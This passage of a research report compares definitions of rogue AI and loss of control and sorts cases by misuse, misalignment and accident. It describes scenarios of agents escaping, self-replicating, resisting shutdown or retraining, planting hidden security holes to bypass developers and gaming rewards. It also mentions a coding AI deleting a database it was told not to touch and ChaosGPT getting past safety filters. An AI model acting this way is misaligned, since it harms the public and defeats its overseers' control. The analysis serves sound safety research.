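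The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., July 2026) is more explicit about intent. It grew out of a meeting in May of more than 100 people from 13 countries. Its definition of loss of control is close to the one from 2025, with AI systems operating "outside of human control" and no clear path back. It includes people passively giving up control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The scenarios range "from being accidental to intentional", and they can come about when people decide to release highly autonomous agents.

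Bengio and colleagues cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy, and that some earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. They report fears among scientists that such agents could soon become something like an invasive species on the internet. The comparison fits because people sometimes release an animal on purpose and can't get it back, and the damage doesn't depend on their intentions. But it describes a possible future, and they also write that current abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control.

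In the Singapore definition of active loss of control, AI systems undermine controls "in pursuit of their own goals". This phrase is harder to apply to deliberate cases. If a criminal orders an AI to escape, it is unclear whether escaping is the AI's own goal or the criminal's. Under Bengio's Definition 2, an autonomous entity's own goals may be subgoals of goals that people gave it, so the case fits. A stricter reading would exclude it, contrary to what Bengio and colleagues write elsewhere on the same page about intentional scenarios.

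### Degrees of severity and persistence

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition that officials could act on and found no agreement on one. They worry that people will raise the alarm over trivial incidents until nobody takes the term seriously, and that officials will miss the early signs of a serious case.

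One disagreement they describe is over how capable the AI has to be. Hendrycks and his co-authors appear to put loss of control at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than humans, and some other writers refer to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus has moved closer to Russell's position. Its 2025 edition mentioned "advanced AI systems such as AGI", but the 2026 wording omits AGI.

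Definitions also differ on whether people have to lose control or only oversight. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do by themselves, writes about systems operating "beyond human oversight". This condition is easier to meet, since an agent can act unobserved for weeks while its owner could still switch it off. A definition from the think tank RAND also starts from failed oversight, but adds that the consequences are "unintended and potentially catastrophic". The word "unintended" seems to exclude an AI that somebody told to escape.

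Stix and colleagues also looked at how other industries use "loss of control", but this was little help. For carmakers, it can mean a skid that takes a car off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or merely a lost radioactive source.

They then tried working backwards from the disasters that people have imagined. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of these ended in human extinction, and the others included engineered pandemics, disrupted infrastructure and a large war. They compared the scenarios by severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This led them to three categories:

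- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain, with damage below about 1.4 billion dollars. They adapted this threshold from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control:** damage that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction. The other four belong here.

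They don't count deviation as loss of control. Their examples of deviation include a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after people had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both AIs went against their principals, but no one struggled to regain control. In one of the bounded scenarios, by contrast, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

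It is sensible to put the database incident and human extinction in separate categories, but the evidence for the boundary is weak. All 12 scenarios lie above the threshold, and Stix and colleagues argue from this that writers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events. Most of the 130 works, however, didn't use the phrase at all, and people who invent scenarios about AI tend to choose dramatic ones, so the sample may reflect which stories are worth telling more than what the term should mean.

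A larger problem with the measurements is that Stix and colleagues used the same figure for economic damage on both axes, because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the chart can't show a severe but brief disaster or a minor harm that lasted for decades. They acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent. Money is also a poor measure of some outcomes that concern Bengio, such as a permanent tyranny in which nobody dies. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

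The three degrees also depend on an existing definition of loss of control, which a scenario had to meet before it was placed on the scale. Without that requirement, an obedient AI that killed everyone on its owner's orders would count as strict loss of control.

Of the works on loss of control, the *Playbook* comes closest to Bengio's idea of potentially rogue AI. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger is either misalignment or a pure malfunction. They argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because pure malfunctions might still happen. They don't list a person who gives a malicious order among the triggers, whereas Bengio puts such a person first.

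### Control as getting what you want

All these definitions use the word "control" without explaining it in much detail. The Singapore Consensus glossary describes control as monitoring a system and intervening where necessary so that it "behaves as desired". By this description, control is something people do, so an owner who never monitors a perfectly obedient agent isn't exercising control.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that writers can't explain what people would lose without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't put anyone in control of it. In one of their examples, a farmer who can't cook goes hungry even after a great harvest, so even perfect control over his fields wouldn't get him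 what he wants.

They name four things that a person or group needs to be in control:

- They can set goals and change them.
- They have a working control loop, which means that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety.
- The goals of the different parts of their system are sufficiently aligned with one another.

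An AI can damage any of these without taking anything over. Suppose an AI system that summarises sensor readings for the operators of a power grid starts to give them wrong figures. The operators can't see what is happening, so their control loop no longer works and they can't keep the power on. The AI doesn't control the grid, and anyone could unplug it. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that such losses have been possible for a long time.

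Control in this sense also depends on whose control we mean and over which goals. One group may be in control while another has lost it, and someone who fails at a minor goal may still achieve the major one. This sense of control fits the case of the murderer and his AI well. He achieves the goal he set, so he is in control, while his victims have lost control of nearly everything they cared about. Most definitions of loss of control make us choose between these two descriptions.

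The drawback of this definition is that it is broad enough to include a tenant's loss of control because of a landlord's faulty payment program, or a farmer's because a storm destroys a crop. Chin and colleagues accept that control comes in degrees, but a government that wanted to require companies to report losses of control would also need a rule about how large a reportable loss must be. The *Playbook* tries to provide roughly this kind of rule.

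The table compares the definitions on the five questions. Some entries depend on interpretation, because the wording leaves the point open.

| Definition | Must the system be autonomous? | Must it act against its principals? | How large must the harm be? | Must control be hard to regain? | Does a mere possibility count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI: Bengio, 2023 | Yes | No | Catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity | No | Yes for "potentially rogue", no for "rogue" |
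| Rogue AI: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023 | Probably, since it must pursue goals | Only if "our" means its principals | No minimum | No | No |
| Loss of control: Bengio in the 2025 report | Yes if active, no if passive | No, but it must be outside anyone's control | No minimum | Yes, with no clear path | No |
| Loss of control: Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 report | Yes if active, no if passive | No, but it must be outside anyone's control | No minimum | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No |
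| Loss of control: Stix and colleagues | Not stated | No, a pure malfunction is enough | Above about 1.4 billion dollars | Yes, to varying degrees | No, but a "state of vulnerability" describes the possibility |
| Loss of control: Bengio and colleagues in the Singapore Consensus | Yes if active, no if passive | No | No minimum | Yes, with no clear path | No |
| Loss of control: Chin and colleagues | No | No | No minimum | No | No |

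### Rogue but under control, and the reverse

Imagine a rich man owns an AI agent that designs pathogens better than any team of scientists. He tells it to kill as many people as it can. The agent makes its own plans, reports to him every evening, and would stop at once if he told it to. He never tells it to stop, and a billion people die.

This agent is rogue in Bengio's sense, because it acted autonomously and the result was catastrophic. It was never out of control by the definition in either International AI Safety Report, because one man could direct it throughout. The virus may have been beyond anyone's control after its release, but the definitions concern the AI. If the man died of the virus halfway through, nobody else could give the agent orders or shut it down, and it carried on, it would then meet the definition of loss of control, even though its goal, abilities and behaviour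 had not changed.

The opposite case needs less powerful AI. Thousands of small AI agents could copy themselves between neglected computers without anyone's instructions, earning a little cryptocurrency to pay for processing. Removing them all would mean cleaning millions of computers in every country, which no government would be willing to pay for. The agents would exchange messages with one another, and the only damage would be slightly higher electricity bills.

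These agents fit the 2026 definition because they are outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. They are not rogue in Bengio's sense, or even potentially rogue unless they could do something far worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors might call them rogue, since using other people's computers is against those people's interests. The agents don't clearly fit any of Stix and colleagues' categories, because they are too hard to remove to count as a deviation and do too little damage to count as bounded loss of control. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people would have lost almost no control, because they could still achieve practically everything they wanted.

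The agents' harmlessness would be reassuring only while their abilities stayed the same. If they improved themselves, or if someone gave them a better model to run on, they could become potentially rogue after it was too late to recall them.

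## Is a rogue AI a case of misuse, misalignment or accident?

In Bengio's sense, a rogue AI is a system that acts without a human approving each step and does catastrophic harm. The term describes what the system does, so a rogue AI could result from misuse, misalignment or an accident, just as a wildfire can start from arson, lightning or a campfire that somebody forgot to put out.

Misuse, misalignment and accident all describe the origin of a harm, but misalignment depends on a different fact from the other two. A harm is misuse if a human wanted it and an accident, in the wide sense, if no human did. It involves misalignment if the system departed from what its principal wanted. A system can obey or disobey its principal whether or not the principal wants to do harm, and a rogue AI can fall under any of the four resulting combinations.

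### Four kinds of rogue AI

The table below is original to this report. "Wanted harm" means the person who gave the instruction wanted to hurt somebody, though perhaps less badly than happened. "Followed the instruction" means the system tried to do what that person meant.

| | The system followed the instruction | The system departed from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The person wanted harm | Obedient weapon | Weapon that exceeds its orders |
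| The person did not want harm | Faithful execution of a bad order | Misaligned system |

The agent that kills as many people as it can because its owner told it to is an obedient weapon. Bengio's military AI would be a weapon that exceeds its orders, because it is told only to destroy the enemy's computer networks but comes to see the enemy's people as obstacles. The army wanted to hurt its enemy but had not asked for a massacre. Bengio's climate agent is a misaligned system, since the people who gave it the task wanted a stable climate without anyone being killed.

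A less familiar case is an AI that faithfully carries out a bad order. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, quotes an early example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program did what he asked and what he meant, but he had asked for the wrong thing.

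In a catastrophic version, many governments might jointly order an AI agent to close every coal and gas power station within a month. They mean exactly that, and the agent does it. Water pumps, hospitals and food transport fail in midwinter, and hundreds of millions of people die. One difference from Bengio's climate agent is that the people who instructed that agent could say they never meant it to kill anyone, while the governments would have to admit that their agent closed the power stations as they had meant it to.

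This kind of case will probably become rarer as AI improves. Wiener's factory program had no information about the market for bottles, but an agent smarter than every human would foresee the deaths and know that the governments didn't want them. If it followed its orders and closed the power stations anyway, without warning them, Shah and colleagues would probably call that misalignment, because the system would knowingly have caused harm that its developer didn't want.

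The line between wanting harm and not wanting it is also blurred. In the comments on his post about accidents and misuse, Krueger asked Rob Bensinger whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or only that they could have predicted it. He also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Critch and Krueger describe people who don't care whether the human species survives and who deploy a powerful AI for the sake of some other value, with extinction as an inevitable side effect. These people don't aim to kill anyone, so they fall in the same row of the table as the governments that closed the power stations, which seems too lenient. A third row for indifference would be more accurate, but the line between carelessness and indifference would be hard to draw.

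### Seven cases

The next table gives the verdicts for seven cases. Most of them depend on some assumption about the details.

| Case | Is it misuse? | Is it misalignment? | Is it a rogue AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot advises a human attacker | Yes | Not with the user | No, because a human carries out the attack |
| An agent obeys an order to kill | Yes | Not with the user, but yes with humanity | Yes, if the killing is on a vast scale |
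| Bengio's climate agent designs a deadly virus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody releases an agent with orders to resist shutdown | Only if that person wants harm | Not with that person, at least at first | Only once it does catastrophic harm |
| A limited cyberattack spreads worldwide against its author's wishes | Yes, for the attack the author wanted | Probably, for the rest | Only if an AI chose how to spread and the harm was catastrophic |
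| A state's weapon system carries out a massacre as intended | Yes in the ordinary sense, no in DeepMind's | Not with the state | Usually not |
| An automated control system acts on a faulty sensor | No | No, it is a mistake | Rarely |

In the chatbot case, it is unclear how much the human contributes. A man who keeps typing "what next?" and does whatever the answer tells him plays much the same role as Auto-GPT did for ChatGPT. He approves every step, so the system is not autonomous, but he may not understand any of them. It still seems right to call this misuse as long as the idea of attacking was his and he could give up at any time. If the chatbot had chosen the goal and talked him into it, his approval would mean much less, and there would be a good case for calling the system rogue.

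**The climate agent.** Nobody wanted the deaths, so this is an accident in the wide sense. It is also a case of misalignment. The agent's instructions never spelled out what harm was, but Shah and colleagues count flawed instructions as a source of misalignment.

The people behind the deliberate releases mentioned in the Singapore Consensus may not want to hurt anyone. Critch and Krueger include developers who would not normally threaten human welfare but who give in to morally confusing arguments, possibly from an AI system. For example, a programmer who becomes convinced that AI systems deserve freedom might order an agent to copy itself around the internet and never let anyone switch it off. If a catastrophe followed, it would happen because the agent faithfully carried out a bad order. If the programmer had wanted the catastrophe, he would have been using the agent as a weapon.

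Suppose he regrets this after a week and tells the agent to stop. If it refuses and keeps following his original instruction, it is aligned with what he wanted when he released it but not with what he wants now. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, which perhaps favours his present wishes, but they weren't writing about people who change their minds. Either way, people have lost control of the agent, since nobody can direct it. It isn't rogue until it does catastrophic harm, though it may be potentially rogue from the start.

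Suppose a gang tells an AI agent to lock one shipping company's computers and demand a ransom. The agent also spreads through shared software to banks, ports and hospitals worldwide, which the gang never wanted. The attack on the shipping company is misuse. Whether the spread is misalignment or a mistake depends on its cause. If training left the agent with a tendency to enter every computer it could reach, Shah and colleagues would call the spread misalignment. If the gang gave the agent a wrong map of the company's network, the cause is *extrinsic*, meaning it lies in the outside world, and the spread is a mistake.

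In the table of four kinds, the agent counts as a weapon that exceeds its orders, but only because "harm" there includes the ransom. If "harm" meant only the worldwide disaster, which the gang didn't want, the agent would count as a misaligned system. Bensinger counted the would-be dictator's failure as an accident, but that doesn't settle this case, because the gang did get what it wanted, besides causing a great deal of harm it didn't intend.

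Whether the case involves a rogue AI is a separate question. An ordinary computer worm isn't autonomous, however many machines it infects, because it follows rules its author fixed in advance and sets no subgoals. An AI agent that found its own ways to spread would be autonomous. But an outage that cost a trillion dollars and killed few people would probably still not count as catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. A long failure of water, food and medicine supplies might.

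DeepMind's definition of misuse doesn't cover a state that carries out a massacre with a weapon it built itself. The massacre is still obviously misuse in the ordinary sense, even if the weapon works perfectly.

Bengio argues in his 2023 post that countries should ban lethal autonomous weapons because such a system has autonomy and the ability to kill "from day 1". He adds that a rogue AI could take over weapons that people had built for themselves. An autonomous weapon therefore meets the condition of autonomy by design, but a massacre in one town is too small to meet the condition on size. If a state used the same weapons across a continent and killed hundreds of millions of people, the system would count as a rogue AI, though it behaved no differently. If an officer approved every strike, it would never count as one, however many people died. This result is uncomfortable because the victims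 have no reason to care whether an officer approved the strike, but it follows from the definition, and we can use a different word for what the state did.

Suppose a dam's sensor shows low water when the water is high, so the control system keeps the gates shut and the dam bursts. The reason for the failure is extrinsic, so it counts as a mistake, like the burnt-out power line in Shah and colleagues' example.

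The dam's control system doesn't fit the table of four kinds very well. It tried to do what its operators meant, and they wanted no harm, so it belongs with the faithful execution of a bad order. But the order was fine, and only the information was wrong. If "followed the instruction" meant that the system succeeded, it would count as misaligned, which fits even worse.

A control system with fixed rules has little autonomy, and a burst dam is too small a catastrophe for Bengio's definition, so a rogue AI would require a much more extreme case. For example, a country might let an AI agent plan its nuclear defence and launch missiles without asking anyone, and a false radar reading might lead the agent to start a war. That agent would be rogue in Bengio's sense, even though nothing was wrong with its goals. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than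 severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because practices such as testing have already made it extremely rare for human mistakes to cause harm on that scale. They concede that this is partly because they set the bar for severe harm very high. One of their recommendations is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which would rule out the nuclear agent.

### Is the obedient weapon just misuse?

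The agent that obeys an order to kill is the best example for people who think the term "rogue AI" is unnecessary. A man wanted people dead and used a machine to kill them, so the police would look for him, and a jury would hardly care how the machine picked its targets. The agent also never broke away from whoever was in charge, which is part of what "going rogue" means in ordinary English.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung further support this objection by arguing that catastrophic misuse seems to require an AI that is at least fairly well aligned with the person misusing it. Someone who can't get an AI to act reliably on his goals can't use it to set up a dictatorship. Evan Murphy, another commenter on Krueger's post, similarly used "misuse" for what people may do once they have an AI that is aligned with its operators. If so, an AI weapon that obeys a murderer is aligned with its user, and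 it seems confusing to use the same term for it and for an AI that nobody managed to align.

The reply is that "misuse" describes the man's order but leaves out what happens afterwards. Anyone who wanted to kill a million people used to need many helpers, any of whom could refuse, lose their nerve or go to the police. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor depends less on other people as AI automates more actions. One person can use a car as a weapon today, and may be able to use a fleet of cars in future. Once the man has given his order, no human needs to approve anything the agent does, and perhaps no human can stop it.

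This affects which defences work. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users, restrict access and guard the model's weights against theft. These measures work before the agent starts, or while it still runs on a computer that the developer controls. After that, somebody has to find the agent and disable it, and that job is much the same whether a murderer sent the agent or its goals went wrong in training.

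But the reply depends heavily on the claim that nobody can stop the agent, and Bengio's definition doesn't require that. If the owner gets a report every evening and can call the agent off, the police could end the killing by arresting him and stopping the agent. "Misuse" would then cover nearly everything the police needed to know, and "rogue" would add only that he hadn't approved each killing.

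An agent ordered to kill might become harder to call off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as gaining power and resources and staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. A capable AI might therefore seek them whatever else it was trying to do. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals, which have no limits in time or space, such as "maximize pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight". An order to kill as many people as possible is also open-ended. An agent that adopted it as its final goal would kill fewer people if it were shut down, so it would have a reason to resist its owner as well as the police.

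Some philosophers doubt that AI systems would seek power in this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Sharadin's (2024) argument that gaining extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than gaining a moderate amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides as well as benefits. They reply that extreme power would be useful for many open-ended goals, and that an AI far superior to humans could gain it with few downsides. Sharadin's argument also seems weaker for this agent than for most, because everyone who might stop it is already one of its targets.

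If the agent's final goal were to do whatever its owner wanted, it would stop when he told it to. But the same order could also produce an agent that would exceed its orders, and the owner might not be able to tell which kind he had until he changed his mind. So the objection is right about who deserves the blame, but it may overestimate how well we can judge the danger from the owner's intentions once the agent is running.

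### Is the obedient weapon misaligned with humanity?

Someone could accept all this and still think that "rogue" is unnecessary, because the obedient weapon is already misaligned with everyone except its owner.

Critch and Krueger give a definition that works this way. They describe alignment as a system behaving well according to the values of another entity, which can be a human, an institution or humanity as a whole. They focus mainly on *prepotent* AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and whose effects people could not stop or reverse even if everyone agreed to try. They count a prepotent AI as misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's orders, so an AI that exterminated humanity at its owner's request would be as misaligned as one that did so on its own initiative. Under this definition, the difference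 between the two columns of the table would disappear for the worst cases.

Critch and Krueger's "misaligned" still doesn't mean the same as Bengio's "rogue". An agent that killed a billion people but left the others able to survive would be rogue in Bengio's sense but not misaligned in Critch and Krueger's. They accept that other writers might set the threshold elsewhere, so this difference isn't very important. They also deliberately avoid assuming that the dangerous system is an agent, and they count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system. Many programs that together made the Earth uninhabitable could therefore be misaligned in their sense without any of them being rogue in Bengio's.

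The nuclear agent with the false radar reading is a harder case. Critch and Krueger's test is based on results, so the agent would be misaligned if humanity couldn't survive the war. But most people who call an AI misaligned mean that something is wrong with its goals. By that standard, an agent that tried to protect everyone would be both aligned with humanity and rogue. Calling it misaligned would suggest changing its goals, but it needed more accurate radar or no access to missiles.

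The obedient weapon is the opposite case of the same problem. Aligning it better with its user would make it a more reliable killer. A goal that overrides the user's, such as protecting people from harm, would help because the agent would then refuse to kill. Reporting only that the agent was misaligned doesn't tell us whether it needed to follow its user more closely or less.

If we called every AGI that killed everyone "misaligned", we would need new words to say whether anyone had wanted the deaths, a distinction Steven Byrnes wanted to keep. It is therefore accurate to call an AGI that killed everyone on its user's orders misaligned with humanity, as long as we also say that it was aligned with its user.

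### Cases that change category

A harm can begin as misuse and become misalignment. In his account of how competition selects for autonomy, Bengio writes that AI systems could manipulate and deceive people "initially for the benefit of people setting up the AI goals". Scammers might, for example, run thousands of copies of a fraud agent, change each copy slightly, and keep the ones that avoid detection longest. At first the agents only do what the scammers want. After many rounds, the surviving copies may be the ones best at hiding from everybody, including the scammers. If some of them then ignore an order to shut down, the misuse has become misalignment, though it would be hard to say exactly when.

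Sometimes an AI goes rogue after people give it more freedom, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that writes software and is rewarded whenever programmers accept one of its changes. It learns to aim for acceptance rather than good code. While people check its work carefully, the two aims lead to fairly similar behaviour. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less supervision, and it slips in a change with a hidden security hole that later lets it bypass the developers altogether. Training produced the wrong goal, and the decision to relax supervision allowed the AI to do damage, so an investigator could reasonably describe this as misalignment or as careless management.

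Critch and Krueger also consider changes outside the AI. An AI that people could survive at deployment may become unsurvivable if humanity's ability to cope declines, for instance because a war has destroyed resources, even though the AI behaves as before. In Bengio's terms, an agent whose virus the world could stop by quickly producing a vaccine becomes potentially rogue if somebody bombs the vaccine factories, even though no one has misused the agent and its goals haven't changed.

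In another of Critch and Krueger's examples, one group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning work online, and the system is safe only because it lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. The system finds and uses the algorithm, and becomes impossible to stop. Critch and Krueger say neither group is solely responsible. This looks like a structural risk, but an investigator who examined the system afterwards might find only a misaligned AI.

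The category can also change when a system changes hands. Critch and Krueger sort disasters by what the developers knew and allowed. If the developers knew that their system was dangerous and didn't permit its release, the disaster counts as *involuntary deployment*. This covers terrorists who take the system by force and release it, as well as a running copy of the AI that adopts its own deployment as a goal and escapes. Most people would call the theft misuse and the escape misalignment. For the developers, both are failures to contain a dangerous system, and better security might have prevented either.

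It is therefore often more useful to label each stage of a case than the whole case. If the terrorists told the stolen system to attack one country and it went on to attack the rest, the theft was a security failure by the developers, the order was misuse, and the later attacks may have been misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect defences against each part to remain useful in mixed cases, and suggest that researchers also look for defences against particular mixtures. A weapon that exceeds its orders may well need such a defence, because the people trying to stop it would want to know exactly what it was told to do, and only the criminals could tell them.

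## Where do published lists of AI risks put rogue AI?

A rogue AI is hard to place in a list of AI risks because people can build one on purpose or end up with one they didn't want. The International AI Safety Report puts both kinds under malfunctions, but other lists classify them differently. Three agents from the previous section are useful for comparing the lists: the one that obeys an order to kill, the climate agent that designs a virus nobody asked for, and the one that a programmer sets loose because he thinks AI systems deserve freedom.

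### Rogue AI under two headings

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort risks by their source. They name four sources and give each a type of cause:

- **Malicious use** (intentional): people use AI to do large-scale harm.
- **AI race** (environmental or structural): competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand over control to them.
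- **Organizational risks** (accidental): complex systems, and the organisations that build them, produce accidents such as Chernobyl.
- **Rogue AIs** (internal): people fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

The climate agent belongs under the last heading, presumably because the trouble starts inside the system. One mechanism Hendrycks and his co-authors describe there is *proxy gaming*, in which an AI pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but scored more than it would have by racing properly. Another mechanism is *goal drift*, in which an AI's goals change over time. Something it first pursued as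 a means can become an end in itself, as money does for some people.

The killing agent belongs under malicious use, where the subsection "Unleashing AI Agents" warns that malicious people "could intentionally create rogue AIs". Its example is ChaosGPT, the joke agent that Bengio also mentions. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and ran it as an agent with orders to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". ChaosGPT gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people, but it couldn't make good long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

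Rogue AI is therefore both one of the four sources and an example of another. Hendrycks and his co-authors give it a separate heading because malicious people, competition and careless organisations are problems with many dangerous technologies, whereas rogue AI is a "unique risk" of this one. But they also use the phrase "unique risk" in the subsection on unleashing agents, because people could build AIs that pursue dangerous goals. A technology like dynamite can't be given a goal, so ChaosGPT is as specific to AI as the boat that went in circles.

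The programmer's freed agent also falls under malicious use, though he means no harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that letting powerful AIs loose could cause mass destruction even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Their list of people who might do this includes believers in "accelerationism", who want AI development to go as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. It also includes users who grow attached to chatbots and want them to have rights, whom the paper calls "well-intentioned". The label "malicious" doesn't fit these people, though "intentional" does, because they mean to release the AI.

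The paper treats its four sources of risk as connected and has a section on the links between them. It discusses autonomous weapons under the AI race but calls them a possible "on-ramp" to malicious use, accidents and loss of control. It also warns that a careless organisation could leak an AI or let somebody steal it. Selection among competing AIs, which Bengio counts as a route to rogue AI, appears under the AI race as well. A rogue AI could therefore come from any of the four sources. This overlap is to be expected, because three of the headings describe what people do and the fourth describes a kind of system.

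### How and when did the system become dangerous?

An older scheme, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), has no separate heading for rogue AI because every entry is a way an AI system can become dangerous. It sorts systems into eight categories by how they became dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. The examples below are Yampolskiy's.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
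|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access, perhaps even a janitor, sabotages the software | A hacker flips a plus to a minus, and an AI meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that don't match human values | A user gives a badly thought-out command |
| Environment | Scientists run an AI that they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
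| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | The system pretends to be harmless for years and then takes over |

The killing agent goes in the first row. It became dangerous before deployment if somebody built it to kill, or after deployment if somebody ordered an ordinary agent to kill. The freed agent is in the same row, since Yampolskiy mentions "machine rights fighters" who might help an AI escape from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free. The heading "on purpose" describes them better than "malicious use" does. The climate agent became dangerous by mistake, because its designers gave it bad goals or its users gave it a bad order.

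This works well for simple cases, but Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems he describes could fit several categories, and says he put each where it was most likely to occur. The line between "by mistake" and "independently" is especially hard to draw. He puts an AI that kills people to protect itself under "by mistake", and an AI that evolves its own goals at humanity's expense under "independently". An investigator might not be able to tell the two apart, particularly if the designers' mistake was to build a system that could rewrite itself.

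One of his examples of a mistake isn't a mistake by the builders' standards. He writes that an AI Islamic State designed to enforce Sharia law might work exactly as intended and still seem malevolent in the West, and that Islamic State might think the same of a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such a system has direct alignment but arguably lacks social alignment. It would fit at least as well under "on purpose".

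Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its builder can include every fault that could otherwise arise by accident. He also thought the deliberate cases answered critics who said the feared side effects might never appear in real advanced systems, since a system designed to be dangerous doesn't depend on side effects. His argument shows that the worst deliberate case is at least as bad as the worst accident, but not that deliberate cases are more likely, and Bengio's formula requires both probabilities.

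### Who is accountable?

Yampolskiy's scheme assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that there may be no such intention when a harm involves several systems that people built for different purposes. They wanted a complete list of society-wide risks, so they borrowed fault tree analysis from safety engineering. In this method, an engineer starts with the outcome to avoid and asks a question at each branch. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints.

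Critch and Russell's paper "TASRA" sorts AI risks into six types that are meant to cover every case. It uses three questions about accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell acknowledge that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also leave nothing out.

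1. **Diffusion of responsibility.** No single institution is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.
2. **Bigger than expected.** The effects of a technology spread further than its makers foresaw. In one story, a company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
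3. **Worse than expected.** The makers want a large, good effect and get a bad one. An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, so it gradually teaches people to distrust one another.
4. **Willful indifference.** The makers don't care about the moral consequences. A company's automated testing finds that it can gain users by making them cause problems for each other, and the company ignores employees who complain.
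5. **Criminal weaponization.** Criminals turn a technology to harmful ends, for example by making delivery drones carry explosives.
6. **State weaponization.** States use AI to kill people in war.

None of the six types is called misalignment or rogue AI. The killing agent is type 5 if a criminal owns it and type 6 if a state does. The climate agent is normally type 3, but it becomes type 4 if its developers knew about the danger and didn't care. Type 4 covers indifference, which has no category in the previous section's two-by-two table. It would also fit Krueger's companies that take an obvious risk for private gain.

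The freed agent probably belongs to type 3, because the programmer expects a good result. Critch and Russell's scheme therefore groups the programmer with the people who built the climate agent, whereas the two earlier schemes group him with the murderer. Both groupings are reasonable, because he released the agent on purpose but didn't want the harm, and the schemes use different criteria.

Critch and Russell also call Bengio's 2023 post a "clear and concise logical argument" for the danger from a single misaligned AI, but add that society-wide risks, including extinction, can come from other sources too. Their main example is a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management because automated firms are faster and cheaper, and competitors that keep human managers go out of business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they can make everything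 they need without people. They become too important to shut down, and eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans depend on.

The criticism is fair about scale, because Bengio's definition applies to one system at a time and perhaps no single company in the story could do catastrophic harm alone. It is less fair about origins, because Critch and Russell also say that an account of misalignment misses the misuse of "aligned" systems, but Bengio's post begins its list of dangers with that kind of misuse.

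Even a decision tree doesn't always lead to one answer. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day internet trolls had taught it to write hateful tweets. Critch and Russell suggest in a footnote that Tay might be type 3 (a disappointing product) or perhaps type 5 (a weapon), since its makers wanted something good and the trolls did not. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention Tay at the start of their chapter on rogue AIs as evidence that AI is difficult to control, though Tay did no catastrophic harm.

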